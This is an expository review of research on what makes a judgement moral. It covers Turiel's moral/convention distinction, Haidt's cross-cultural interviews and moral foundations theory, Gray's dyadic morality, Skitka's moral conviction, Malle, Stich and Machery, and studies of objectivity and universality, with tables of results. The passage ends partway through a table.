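Turiel's side replied that the Indians saw a victim where the Americans did not. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would also think it wrong to harm a husband. On this reading, the two groups have the same idea of morality but disagree about what fish does and who can be hurt.

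Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, designed their study to address this reply. They needed to present acts that feel wrong but hurt nobody, and to ask each person whether anybody was hurt. Besides the stories of the eaten dog, the flag used as a cleaning rag and the man with the chicken, they wrote one about a son who breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave and one about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret. For comparison they borrowed three stories from Turiel's research, about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule and a man who eats everything with his hands.

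They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poorer northeast. Each city's sample had 30 better-off adults, 30 poorer adults and the same numbers of better-off and poorer children aged ten to twelve. The better-off adults were university students. The poorer ones included maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, night-school pupils in Recife and passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia. After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish it. Finally, the interviewer described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right.

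People who said that one country had a bad custom were treating the act as wrong everywhere. The table shows how often each group did so, as a percentage of the harmless stories. The middle column of figures counts only cases in which an adult said both that nobody was hurt and that seeing the act would be upsetting.

| Group | Adults, all cases | Adults who saw no harm but were bothered | Children, all cases |
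|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 70 | 76 | 93 |
| Recife, better-off | 26 | 33 | 82 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 64 | 79 | 86 |
| Porto Alegre, better-off | 29 | 28 | 58 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 60 | 72 |
| Philadelphia, better-off | 14 | 10 | 25 |

Adults' answers differed so much by class that students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer people in their own city. The differences between cities were weak for adults and much clearer for children. Class is only a rough label for what separated the groups, because those in Philadelphia also differed in race and religion. But everyone in the Porto Alegre groups was white, and the gap between classes was just as clear there.

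Turiel's reply about the widow does not explain these figures. Adults named a victim other than the person who did the act in only 13% of cases, and the class gap remained after excluding everyone who mentioned harm. The one exception was the story of the brother and sister, where most adults thought somebody might be hurt.

Only 10% of the poorer adults in Philadelphia thought that ignoring a uniform rule was wrong everywhere, so they plainly had the idea of a convention. But 57% said that eating the dog was wrong everywhere, and 87% said so of the man with the chicken, the same share as for pushing a child off a swing. They distinguished morality from convention, as Turiel does, but most treated these harmless acts as moral violations.

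The children in Recife are weaker evidence. Of the poorer ones, 87% also said that ignoring a uniform rule was wrong everywhere. They may have had little idea of convention, as Haidt and colleagues suggest, or thought that a good child condemns whatever an adult asks about. The researchers worried about this too, so they explained to the children beforehand that some customs may differ, and replaced any child who found fault with a girl for dressing all in blue.

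Harm did matter to some groups. Among the students and the better-off Philadelphia children, people's answers on whether someone was hurt matched their answers on whether the act was wrong everywhere (both yes or both no) in 66% of cases, while their answers on whether the act bothered them matched in only 55%. In most of the other groups, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. Philadelphians reported being bothered more than Brazilians did, but the Philadelphia students did not treat this as a reason to condemn the act. Haidt and colleagues infer that cultures differ in whether disgust is enough to justify a moral verdict.

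### When the marks come apart

Haidt and colleagues had shown that people can judge victimless acts in the way Turiel thought they judged only harmful ones. Kelly and colleagues asked whether people always judge harmful acts that way. They noticed that researchers had nearly always asked about playground offences, such as pulling hair, even when interviewing psychopathic murderers.

They therefore wrote stories about adults and put them on a website, where 1,635 people each read two versions of one story. In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. When the law and the principal allowed spanking, 44% of participants said it was OK, compared with 5% when both forbade it. In another, a sergeant roughs up trainee commandos in a mock interrogation. 58% accepted this when the Pentagon had not banned it, and 9% when it had. Participants were also much more willing to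 accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor when the story was set three hundred years ago than when it was set in 2004.

So people can treat a rule about harm as dependent on authority or on the century. The other marks of a moral judgement don't always occur together either. Kelly and colleagues cite the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who found that American college students thought disgusting breaches of etiquette were serious and would be wrong whatever the rules said, but not wrong everywhere. In the 1993 interviews, 62% of the Philadelphia students wanted someone to stop or punish the boy who ignored the uniform rule, though only 7% thought it was wrong in every country to do what he did.

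Turiel's defenders can say that the spanking story mixes a moral matter with a conventional one. A teacher who spanks a child against orders is disobedient as well as violent, and a principal's permission may turn an assault into a recognised punishment. In several of the stories, most people also rejected the act even when it was permitted. Only 14% accepted hair-pulling when nobody had prohibited it, and only 15% accepted the abuse of prisoners. The argument against Turiel is still disputed, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly defend it in *On the Morality of Harm* against criticisms by Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza.

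However, if permission can make it acceptable to hurt someone, this defence limits moral wrongs to cases of *unjustified* harm, and people must decide what is justified before they can apply the test. Dentists, for example, cause pain without acting wrongly. Kelly and colleagues show that no single question in Turiel's interview identifies a moral judgement, but not that people fail to tell morality from convention. Some philosophers go further and doubt that moral judgements are a single kind.

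### Five foundations

Haidt himself explains the dog and the flag by saying that harm is only one of the shared concerns, or moral foundations, on which cultures build. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists five, each of which helped our ancestors with a problem they faced for a very long time. Care helped them protect their children, and fairness helped them cooperate without being cheated. Loyalty held groups together against rivals, authority helped people get on with those above and below them in rank, and sanctity helped them avoid disease.

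The theory says that these concerns are innate, which Graham and colleagues define as "organized in advance of experience" but still open to change. They compare moral learning to the way young rhesus monkeys learned fear in an experiment. After watching one video of an adult monkey reacting with terror to a toy snake, the young monkeys feared the toy too. A video of an adult reacting the same way to flowers did not make them fear flowers. Graham and colleagues suspect that children similarly learn revenge from a few examples but may not learn to love their enemies even after twenty years of Sunday sermons.

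In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) explain how people who share these starting points come to disagree. First, cultures attach the same concern to different things. Compassion began as a response to the distress of one's own child, but it now extends to baby seals in some places and not in others. Second, cultures weigh the concerns differently. Third, they can use one word for virtues that rest on different concerns. Honour may mean keeping one's word or chastity, so two people who praise honour can be praising different things.

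The choice of these five foundations is less secure than the idea that there are several. Haidt and Joseph compared five works on human universals, cultural differences and the behaviour of other primates, and found that suffering, fairness and hierarchy came up in all of them. They added purity because of their own and others' research, and mentioned group loyalty in a note as the most likely fifth. Graham and colleagues expect the list to change and insist only that there is more than one foundation. Haidt has proposed liberty as a sixth.

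The theory became famous for its account of politics. In work that grew out of the Brazilian study, Haidt treats ideological groups as something like separate cultures within one nation. He argues that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations. If so, a liberal who argues from rights may be ignoring most of what a conservative cares about.

Most of the evidence for this comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether someone did something disgusting. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with statements such as that children need to learn respect for authority. This is an odd way to test Haidt's theory, because people have to report the sources of their intuitions, and moral dumbfounding suggests that they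 often cannot. A conservative who has often heard that conservatives respect authority may say that authority matters without judging anyone more severely for disobedience.

### One template

The psychologist Kurt Gray agrees with Haidt that moral judgement is mostly intuitive and varies with culture, but disagrees about its subject. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that everyone judges acts by how closely they resemble a typical case of harm, in which one person intentionally makes another suffer. They call the theory dyadic morality because the typical case involves two parties. Murder closely resembles this case, so people condemn it quickly and agree about it. People disagree about masturbation, which bears little resemblance to the typical case, depending on whether they see a victim.

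Turiel treats harm as a fact about the act that even a small child can perceive, while Gray and Schein count whatever the person judging perceives as harm, including harm to a soul, a family or a whole society. A handbook chapter, *The Moral Domain* (2025), presents Gray and Schein's theory as a combination of the two older ones, taking the central place of harm from Turiel, and intuition and cultural variety from Haidt.

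When Gray and Schein asked people about harm and about impurity, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.87, so high that the two may not be separate things. They also object to the stories that Haidt and others used. Sex with a dead chicken is both stranger and less serious than murder, so if people think about the two differently, the reason may have nothing to do with purity. They report that the differences disappeared with more ordinary stories. If researchers asked about organic food and vaccines instead of sex and blasphemy, they might find that liberals care more about purity than conservatives do.

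Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, accept that people hold many different moral values. But they reject the idea that each value has its own mental mechanism, and the idea that people intuitively condemn acts they see as harmless.

### Same-sex marriage under both accounts

Both camps have written about the dispute over same-sex marriage. According to Haidt and Joseph, liberals see it as a question of the couple's welfare and rights. Conservatives understand those arguments but also have other intuitions, including disgust and a concern for social order. On this account, the two sides could agree completely about the effects of such marriages and still disagree about whether to allow them, because they weigh the same considerations differently.

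Gray and Schein argue that both sides of the dispute over same-sex marriage want to prevent suffering but disagree about where it will occur. Supporters are concerned about the suffering of people kept from marrying the person they love, while many opponents believe that burning in hell is a real danger. After Gray and Schein made this argument in a newspaper, a Southern Baptist preacher emailed to thank them for seeing that his congregation opposed same-sex marriage because they thought it harmful.

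In Stevenson's terms, Gray treats much of the quarrel as a disagreement in belief, whereas on Haidt's account a large disagreement in attitude remains. They would therefore expect different arguments to work. If Gray is right, an opponent who stops believing in hell and in damage to families should have little left to object to, whereas Haidt's account implies that the opponent may keep objecting and will look for new reasons.

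Haidt and Joseph advise supporters of same-sex marriage to talk less about rights and more about lifelong commitment and stability for children. That may be good advice, but we could not tell from its success which theory is correct, because a stable home is good both for social order and for the children.

### Comparing violations two at a time

In February 2022 the polling company YouGov studied what liberals and conservatives think is wrong by showing pairs of short descriptions to 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States. It asked them which act was worse, or whether the two were about the same. One pair described a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Scott Clifford and colleagues had written the 74 descriptions, each of an act that violates one moral foundation and has nothing to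 do with politics.

The researchers used these choices to give each act a severity score. Leaving ties aside, their model says that

log(odds that people call act A worse than act B) = severity of A − severity of B

Two acts with equal scores would divide people evenly, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The researchers then calculated separate scores for people on the left and on the right and correlated the two sets. The correlation would be 1 if both sides ranked the acts the same way.

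The correlation was 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.91 in the United States. It was still 0.82 between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and those who called themselves strongly conservative, and 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters. The lowest figure, 0.63, was between the strongly left and strongly right in the United Kingdom, but these groups were so small that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.89.

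In April 2023 YouGov gave another 2,321 Americans pairs of items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead. The correlation between left and right fell to 0.37, and between the two extremes it was close to zero. People with different politics therefore describe their principles very differently but largely agree about which acts are worse. Liberals ranked sanctity low as a principle, for example, but judged the degrading acts about as harshly as conservatives did.

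The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the acts varied much more in severity than the questionnaire items did in importance, and people agree on a ranking more easily when the differences are large. A ranking also does not show which acts people consider wrong. Two voters may agree that cruelty to a dog is worse than disrespect to a boss, while only one of them thinks that disrespect is wrong at all. The researchers deliberately left out political issues such as same-sex marriage and abortion, which was sensible because people may answer questions about them out of loyalty to their party, but this limits the finding to everyday conduct.

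Within that limit, the study counts against Haidt's account of politics. If liberals and conservatives have such similar intuitions, differences in those intuitions can hardly explain their political disagreements. The study counts much less strongly against the idea that there are several foundations, since left and right might share all five. The foundation that an act violated accounted for 38% of the variation in severity in the United Kingdom and 31% in the United States, so it predicted people's judgements only in part. The study does not establish Gray's theory either, because nobody asked the participants whether the acts caused harm.

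### The observation that would decide

Gray predicts that people's condemnation of an act will fade if they come to believe that it hurts nobody, but Haidt predicts that it will often survive if the act is disloyal, disrespectful or disgusting.

The 1993 interviews seem to favour Haidt, since many people denied that anyone was hurt and condemned the act anyway. Gray and Schein would answer that people perceive harm automatically, whatever they tell an interviewer. They report finding this even for acts such as masturbation. But in Haidt and colleagues' model, condemning an act can itself lead people to see harm in it. For example, one child who was sure that the woman should not have cut up the flag hesitantly suggested that the pieces might clog the drain. Both theories therefore predict that people will see harm in what they condemn, so the correlation of 0.87 is not evidence for one over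 the other.

An experiment could settle the question by changing how much harm people see in an act without changing the act itself. Researchers might describe an unfamiliar funeral custom that most readers would find disgusting, and give some readers convincing evidence that it doesn't harm the mourners, the community or, in the view of everyone involved, the dead. They would need to measure perceived harm before asking for a verdict, and include a test quick enough to catch impressions that people might later deny. They would also need an equally strange and serious case of cruelty for comparison. If removing the harm weakened condemnation of the funeral as much as it weakened condemnation of the cruelty, Gray would be right. If readers who saw no harm on either measure still condemned the funeral just as strongly, something besides harm would have to explain their verdicts.

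Gray would have to say beforehand what counts as seeing no harm. If he can always explain a verdict by pointing to damage to a soul or a society, no result could count against him. The experiment should also include people like the poorer adults of Recife and West Philadelphia. Students' verdicts follow what they say about harm, so an experiment on students alone would probably favour Gray.

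## Moral conviction, and the doubt that morality is a single kind

Turiel, Haidt and Gray disagree about what morality covers, but all three use their own criteria to decide whether someone else's judgement is moral. The psychologist Linda Skitka lets the person who holds an attitude decide whether it is moral. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines moral convictions as attitudes that people themselves see as resting on a basic difference between right and wrong. On this view, no topic is moral for everybody, and people can form a moral conviction quickly or slowly.

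### Asking people what their attitudes rest on

Skitka measures moral conviction by asking people about it. A researcher might first ask for someone's position on abortion, and then ask how far their feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental beliefs about right and wrong". Stich quotes both questions in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (2024). People answer by degree, so an attitude can be held with more or less moral conviction.

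The questions separate moral convictions from preferences and conventions. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) point out in *Attitude moralization* that some Americans simply prefer to have abortion available as a safeguard against unwanted pregnancy. Others take their position from their religious community and have no moral investment in it. Their attitude is closer to a convention, since it would presumably change if the community changed its position. Whether people treat an issue as moral can also change over time. American providers once advertised abortion openly, and the first campaigns to restrict it came from doctors who wanted to stop midwives and homeopaths from competing with them.

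Researchers measure moral conviction separately from attitude strength, which is how extreme, important, certain and central an attitude is. People can feel strongly about things they do not regard as moral. The friend who worries about the host's heart may be certain that the host should leave the steak, and care about this more than anything else that evening, without thinking that the host would wrong anybody by eating it. If researchers measured only conviction, they could not tell whether its effects came from morality or just from caring a lot. By measuring both, they can test whether people with equally strong attitudes but different levels of conviction behave differently, for instance in how far they keep from opponents or how well they settle disputes in groups.

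Skitka and colleagues argue that moral dumbfounding does not count against methods that rely on self-report, because people may be bad at explaining why an attitude is moral but have little trouble recognising that it is. This is plausible, because respondents do not have to say where the attitude came from.

Stich has a different worry, that people may not all understand the word "moral" the same way. He cites a 2008 study in which Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues told participants to call an issue moral if they thought its rightness or wrongness was non-negotiable and objectively grounded. The death penalty was called a nonmoral issue by 72% of participants, putting handicapped children to death by 23%, and rape by 10%. It is hard to believe that a tenth of them thought rape was a matter of preference, so some probably misunderstood the instructions.

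Skitka's own questions are simpler, but Stich knows of nobody who has asked them about one child pushing another off a swing. Most people would say the push was wrong, yet they may not feel that it has much to do with their *core* convictions. The questions may therefore work better for issues people identify with, such as abortion or capital punishment, than for everyday wrongs.

### Two kinds of vegetarian

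People who refuse steak to protect their hearts behave the same way as people who refuse it out of concern for the animal. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, looked for differences behind that behaviour. They were interested in moralization, the process by which something morally neutral comes to seem right or wrong. Their main American example was smoking, which had changed from a personal preference into something immoral, and they thought divorce was moving the other way.

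In 1987 they recruited people who avoided meat, through notices at the University of Pennsylvania and in a natural-food shop, and analysed 103 questionnaires. Participants rated 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat and said which had come first. Thirty-six had started for moral but not health reasons, and 26 for health but not moral reasons. The researchers counted ecological reasons as moral.

The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, scoring an average of 9.9 out of 13.5, against 6.9 for the health vegetarians. The score combined answers to three questions: whether eating meat was repulsive, whether the thought of it made them nauseous, and how much they would like a favourite soup if a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, had fallen into it.

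Rozin and colleagues had also expected the moral vegetarians to dislike the taste, smell, texture and look of meat more, but they found no reliable difference. This result helps to separate moral judgements from judgements of taste. A moral vegetarian can be revolted by the idea of eating a steak and still think it smells delicious.

The moral vegetarians also agreed more with reasons classed as neither moral nor about health. Ben De Groeve, who reviewed a plan to replicate the study, objected that one of these, that killing animals makes people more violent, sounds like a moral reason. His review appears with Nuijten (2025), *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, which approved the plan. Rozin and colleagues had also reported that moral vegetarians rejected a wider range of animal foods, but the replication team recalculated the difference and found that it was not significant,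 which De Groeve confirmed. A misprint may explain the discrepancy, since the 1997 article gives a standard deviation of 9.6 for the moral group, which is impossible for scores that lie between 9 and 27 and average 23.8.

Rozin and colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not show whether the disgust came before or after the moral view. Fessler and colleagues (2003), in *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, reasoned that if disgust came first, people who are easily disgusted should eat less meat. In their survey of 945 adults, such people ate more meat. This suggests that vegetarians usually acquire the moral view first, although disgust at meat in particular could still come first in someone who is not easily disgusted in general.

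### How an attitude becomes moral

If an attitude can be moral for one person and not for another, something must turn it into a moral conviction. In a 2018 paper, Skitka and colleagues argue from two experiments and a survey that the cause is probably neither intuition nor the perception of harm.

In the first experiment, participants had to say whether a picture or a word had appeared on a screen. Each participant saw one of four kinds of photograph: aborted foetuses, abused animals (similarly bloody but unrelated to abortion), disgusting scenes that involved no harm, such as overflowing toilets, or everyday objects. The pictures appeared for either 250 milliseconds, long enough to notice, or 14 milliseconds, too short to notice. Participants then answered questions about abortion in what the researchers presented as a separate study.

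Moral conviction about abortion rose only among people who had consciously seen the foetuses. Their ratings of the issue's importance did not change, which is evidence that conviction is more than attitude strength. A second experiment gave the same result, and in it disgust accounted statistically for the rise in conviction, while anger and perceived harm did not.

The researchers surveyed Americans twice during the 2012 presidential campaign, in early September and in the week before the vote. People's moral conviction about their preferred candidate grew with their enthusiasm for him, and their conviction about the other candidate grew with their hostility towards him. Neither fear nor the harm or benefit people expected from either man's victory predicted changes in conviction. Feelings about one candidate also did not predict changes in conviction about the other.

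These results count against the version of Haidt's account in which disgust from any source, even an unnoticed one, can make an issue seem moral. But Haidt defines an intuition by a person's lack of awareness of the *steps* that led to it, and someone can be aware of a photograph without knowing how it produced a feeling. A person who sees a picture of a foetus for a quarter of a second and feels disgusted seems to have an intuition in this sense. The experiments therefore suggest that the feeling has to be about the issue, but not that it has to involve reasoning.

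The case against harm is incomplete too. Participants in the survey rated harm deliberately, whereas Gray thinks that people perceive it automatically, a possibility that Skitka and colleagues leave open. Many participants in the experiments presumably had moral views on abortion already, and what strengthens a conviction may differ from what creates one. Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) followed people over time in three studies and also found that moralization was driven partly by emotions such as disgust and guilt, and partly by connecting an issue with one's existing idea of oneself as a moral person. For example, people who think of themselves as kind may start to wonder whether eating steak is consistent with being kind.

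### Four judgements under one name

Skitka studies attitudes to issues. Most moral psychologists instead ask people to judge particular acts, and they ask in many ways. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that these researchers are asking for four of the kinds of judgement that he and Robbins distinguish: evaluations, norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame. These differ in what they are about, what information people use to make them and how long people take.

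People can judge anything as good or bad, from a sound to a broken leg, by taking in only the behaviour or the outcome. The brain begins to respond differently to good and bad things within 300 to 600 milliseconds.

Norm judgements are about what people may, must or must not do. They usually concern an intentional action that nobody has performed yet, such as serving steak next Saturday. Malle lists their speed as unknown.

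Wrongness judgements are about intentional actions that somebody has already performed. People who make them consider the agent's reasons as well as the act. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. People made mistakes about 30% of the time when they took less than half a second to decide whether a word named a morally wrong action, and about 11% of the time when they had up to 800 milliseconds.

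People direct blame at a person, for accidents as well as intentional acts. To blame the host, a guest considers whether the host caused the outcome, whether he meant to, what his reasons were, and whether he could and should have prevented it. People can do all this in about 1.6 seconds.

This order of speeds is less certain than it looks, because the figures come from different kinds of measurement. The figure for evaluations is the time to a brain response, but Malle puts the time people take to report that something was morally bad at about 1.6 seconds, the same as for blame.

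It is also uncertain how far people distinguish the four judgements. In one study, participants considered a runaway train that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Of those who were asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of the other participants should have called it wrong, but 49% did. But two other studies found that people gave much the same ratings whether they were asked about wrongness, blame or what is forbidden. Malle suspects that the researchers missed the differences because they asked only about past acts and used rating scales for questions that people normally answer with yes or no.

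Haidt's definition of a moral intuition, a fast and automatic sense of good or bad, fits evaluations best. Malle doubts that anything morally relevant could come before an evaluation that takes 300 milliseconds. He adds that the evaluation must draw on some norm, because otherwise it could be mere dislike. To judge an act wrong, a person must also assess whether it was intentional and whether it broke the norm. Blame requires so much information that calling it an intuition would make the word meaningless.

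Yet Haidt's best-known evidence, the interviews about Julie and Mark, concerns judgements of wrongness. Malle points out that people can justify such a judgement by naming the norm that was broken, but can do little to justify an evaluation such as disliking beets. He therefore regards "because it's incest" as a fitting reason, though Haidt and McHugh do not.

However, Malle does not explain what makes a norm moral. A guest who notices that the host has set out the wrong fork can also think it bad, say it isn't allowed, call it wrong and blame the host.

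### Whether there is anything to define

Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, thinks that philosophers have failed to say what makes a norm moral. Between the 1950s and the 1980s they proposed, among other things, that moral rules apply to everyone in the same circumstances, that they override all other considerations, that people who break them feel guilty or face reproach from others, and that they require concern for others. None of these proposals won general agreement. Some philosophers wanted to describe the concept of a moral norm that people already have, while others wanted to design a better one.

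Anyone describing the concept of morality has to say whose concept they mean. Stich cites research in which American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people differed strikingly in how they sorted a long list of judgements into moral and other kinds. He also cites researchers who report that Hindi has no word for morality and that Chinese may have no good translation.

Another approach treats moral judgement as a natural kind, like gold. Scientists found out what gold is by examining clear samples, not by analysing the word. They identified properties that occur together and concluded that fool's gold was something else. One could read Turiel's research in this way, as the discovery that people treat harmful acts, and only those, as wrong everywhere and regardless of what the authorities say.

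Stich replies that these properties do not always occur together, and that the stories about spanking and whipping are not the only evidence. Nado, Kelly and Stich report in *Moral Judgment* that in Nichols's research on disgusting etiquette, children, unlike the college students, thought it wrong in other groups too for a dinner guest to snort into his water glass and then drink from it, although this hurt nobody. In a later study that Stich worked on, people in seven societies, five of them small-scale, judged harmful acts such as theft and wife-beating less bad if they had happened long ago or far away.

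By 2024 Stich had gone further, arguing that researchers use so many tests for moral judgement that they are often studying different things under one name. Haidt, Koller and Dias, for example, left out Turiel's question about permission from an authority but asked about punishment, which Turiel's school considers irrelevant. Stich concludes that Haidt and Turiel were arguing about different things. He thinks nothing really is a moral judgement, and he recommends that scientists give up the term.

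A footnote in the same paper makes this particular dispute look less hopeless. Stich reports there that Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used Turiel's questions to ask people outside the West about harmless offences like those Haidt used, and that Haidt turned out to be right. The various tests may therefore agree more often than Stich expects, and he admits that nobody has compared them carefully.

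The philosopher Edouard Machery, whose chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology* is titled "Morality: A Historical Invention", thinks that particular societies came to divide norms into moral ones and the rest. Norms themselves seem to exist in every culture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, and they cover everything from theft to how close to stand to someone. In *Evolution of Morality*, Machery and Mallon accept that a capacity for norms evolved, but find no good evidence that people evolved a separate capacity for moral ones.

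Morality could be a historical invention and still be real enough to study, just as money is. In *Delineating the Moral Domain*, Machery (2012) urges psychologists to find out how moral norms differ from other norms, which would make little sense if he thought there was no difference. If he is right that morality is a historical invention, Skitka's questions may measure something real in Americans that does not exist everywhere.

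Turiel's research raises a difficulty for this view. The young children he studied drew their distinction before they had learned the word "moral", so it does not seem to depend on a society having a name for it. Machery could answer that the children are separating harmful acts from harmless ones, and that only some societies turn this into a general division between moral and other norms.

The philosopher Victor Kumar has defended the idea of a natural kind against Stich's evidence. Kumar drops harm from the definition, so the eaten dog is no longer a counterexample. He proposes that people think of moral wrongs as serious, wrong everywhere, independent of authority, and as objective, meaning that when two people disagree, at least one is mistaken. His account requires only that these features usually occur together. Stich objects that most people would probably think it more serious to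 turn up naked at a grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. Kumar can treat that as an exception, but it is harder for him to answer Stich's other objection, that no study had measured all four features in the same people.

Researchers can also work without a definition of morality. Stich accepts that most ordinary concepts have no strict definition, and that philosophers can make progress by discussing examples that everyone counts as moral. The people who rated Liga and colleagues' phrases had little trouble with clear cases. Stich's argument is more worrying for researchers who assume that a result from one test of morality holds for another, since a finding about attitudes that people call moral convictions may not hold for acts that Turiel's questions classify as moral.

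At the steak dinner, the choice of test affects which guests are making a moral judgement.

| View | What makes a judgement moral | Whose objection counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson | It expresses an attitude that brings indignation or shock | The guest who speaks for the animal, and anyone else who is indignant |
| Haidt | It measures a person against a standard the group expects people to meet | The guest who speaks for the animal; also those who mention the fork or cholesterol, in circles that condemn people for such things |
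| Haidt and Kesebir | It belongs to a system that restrains selfishness | Unclear, because the definition is about systems |
| Turiel | It concerns justice, rights or welfare | The guest who speaks for the animal, if animals count |
| Moral foundations theory | It rests on a concern such as care, loyalty or authority | The guest who speaks for the animal; also the one who mentions the fork, if the mistake seems disrespectful |
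| Gray and Schein | The speaker sees someone harming a victim | The guest who speaks for the animal, and anyone else who sees a victim |
| Skitka and colleagues | The speaker takes it to rest on right and wrong | Any guest who takes it that way |
| Malle | It applies a moral norm, which he leaves undefined | The guest who speaks for the animal, who could be making any of the four judgements |
| Kumar | The speaker thinks the wrong serious, general, independent of authority and objective | The guest who speaks for the animal, if she thinks all of this |
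| Machery | It applies a norm that the speaker's society classes as moral | The guest who speaks for the animal, in some societies |
| Stich | Nothing does | Nobody's |

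## How moral judgements compare with judgements of fact, taste and usefulness

If moral judgements are distinct from other judgements, people should make them differently. To test this, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012), in *The Importance of Moral Construal*, had people judge the same actions by different standards. Comparing judgements of murder and cycling would prove little, because murder is also rarer, more serious and more upsetting, and any of these differences could make people answer faster or more firmly.

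### The same actions, judged in two ways

In the first experiment, 44 psychology students considered 104 actions, such as recycling, shoplifting and getting a flu shot. Each student rated a random half of the actions for how morally wrong or right they would be, and the other half for how good or bad they would be for the student personally, which is a judgement of prudence. After each rating, the student said how many other people should do the same, on a scale from nobody to everybody.

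Each action was equally likely to get a moral or a prudential rating, so the actions themselves could not explain a difference between the two kinds of rating. The wording of the scales still might have, since "wrong" can sound stronger than "bad". In the second experiment, both scales therefore ran from "very bad" to "very good". The question about other people was also stricter. Participants had to say whether everyone, without exception, should have to do the action or refrain from it.

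In the third experiment, 145 students judged every action both morally and by a second standard, often switching between the two from one action to the next. The second standard was personal usefulness for half of the students and how pleasant the action would be for the rest.

Each cell in the table gives the moral figure first, then the non-moral one. Extremity is the squared distance of a rating from the average rating. The last row shows how closely a student's rating predicted the answer about other people, and higher numbers mean a closer link.

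| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to rate the action | 3.60 / 3.88 | 3.19 / 3.39 | 3.66 / 3.82 |
| Extremity of the rating | 5.85 / 5.59 | 5.53 / 5.32 | 5.10 / 4.64 |
| Seconds to answer about other people | 1.25 / 1.44 | 1.44 / 1.54 | 1.65 / 1.70 |
| Link between rating and answer | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.58 |

Every difference was in the direction Van Bavel and colleagues predicted, but most were small. Students were only 4 to 7% quicker when they judged morally. Even in the third experiment, which had the largest difference in extremity, a typical moral rating was only about a tenth of a point further from the average on a seven-point scale. Judging morally did not make the students harsher or kinder overall.

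The clearest difference is in universality, or how far people extend a judgement to everyone. In the third experiment, the link between rating and universality was 0.72 for moral ratings, 0.61 for usefulness and 0.56 for pleasantness. Students were therefore most ready to extend their moral judgements to others, followed by their advice about usefulness and then their likings. In the first two experiments, making a moral rating also sped up the next answer when people considered the action morally neutral.

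The instructions may explain part of this result. Van Bavel and colleagues told students that a moral judgement is about whether they "ought" to do something, and that a pragmatic one is about what is good or bad for them personally. Someone who has just decided what she ought to do has nearly decided what others should do, while someone who has been considering her own interests still has to work that out.

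### Who has to be mistaken

Perceived objectivity is the extent to which people treat a claim as having a correct answer, so that if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is mistaken. If two people disagree about whether Boston is north of Los Angeles, one of them must be wrong, but perhaps neither is wrong if they disagree about whether a soup is too salty. Perceived objectivity differs from universality, since someone might want to stop everybody in the world from eating dogs and still think that their objection expresses only a feeling.

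In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements of fact, ethics, convention and taste. The statements included the claims that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, that wearing pyjamas and a bathrobe to a seminar is wrong, and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students said how strongly they agreed with each one and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

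The researchers then picked five statements on which the student had a strong view and said that an earlier participant disagreed. They asked the student whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. A student scored 3 for calling a statement true or false and the other person mistaken, 1 for calling it an opinion on which neither need be mistaken, and 2 for a mixture of these answers.

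Facts averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment with 76 people, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there *can* be a correct answer, so that nobody would use "true" to mean "I'm sure". The averages, in the same order, were 2.70, 2.60, 1.97 and 1.43, and the gap between facts and ethics was no longer reliable. That may be because the factual statement most participants received was now about human evolution instead of geography.

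The evidence for a gap between ethics and taste is much stronger than the evidence for one between ethics and convention. In the first experiment, before students heard of any disagreement, they called the conventions true more often than the ethical statements (55% to 37%). The conventions included rules about red lights and driving on the left, which students may have understood as reports of the law. When the researchers controlled for how strongly people agreed with each statement, ethics ranked reliably above convention only in the second experiment.

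Responses also varied widely between ethical statements, which the averages don't show. The first column of figures shows how many students called a statement true or false rather than an opinion, and the second shows how many people in the later experiment said it could have a correct answer.

| Statement about | True or false (%) | Can have a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank | 61 | 83 |
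| Cheating in a lifeguard exam | 58 | 83 |
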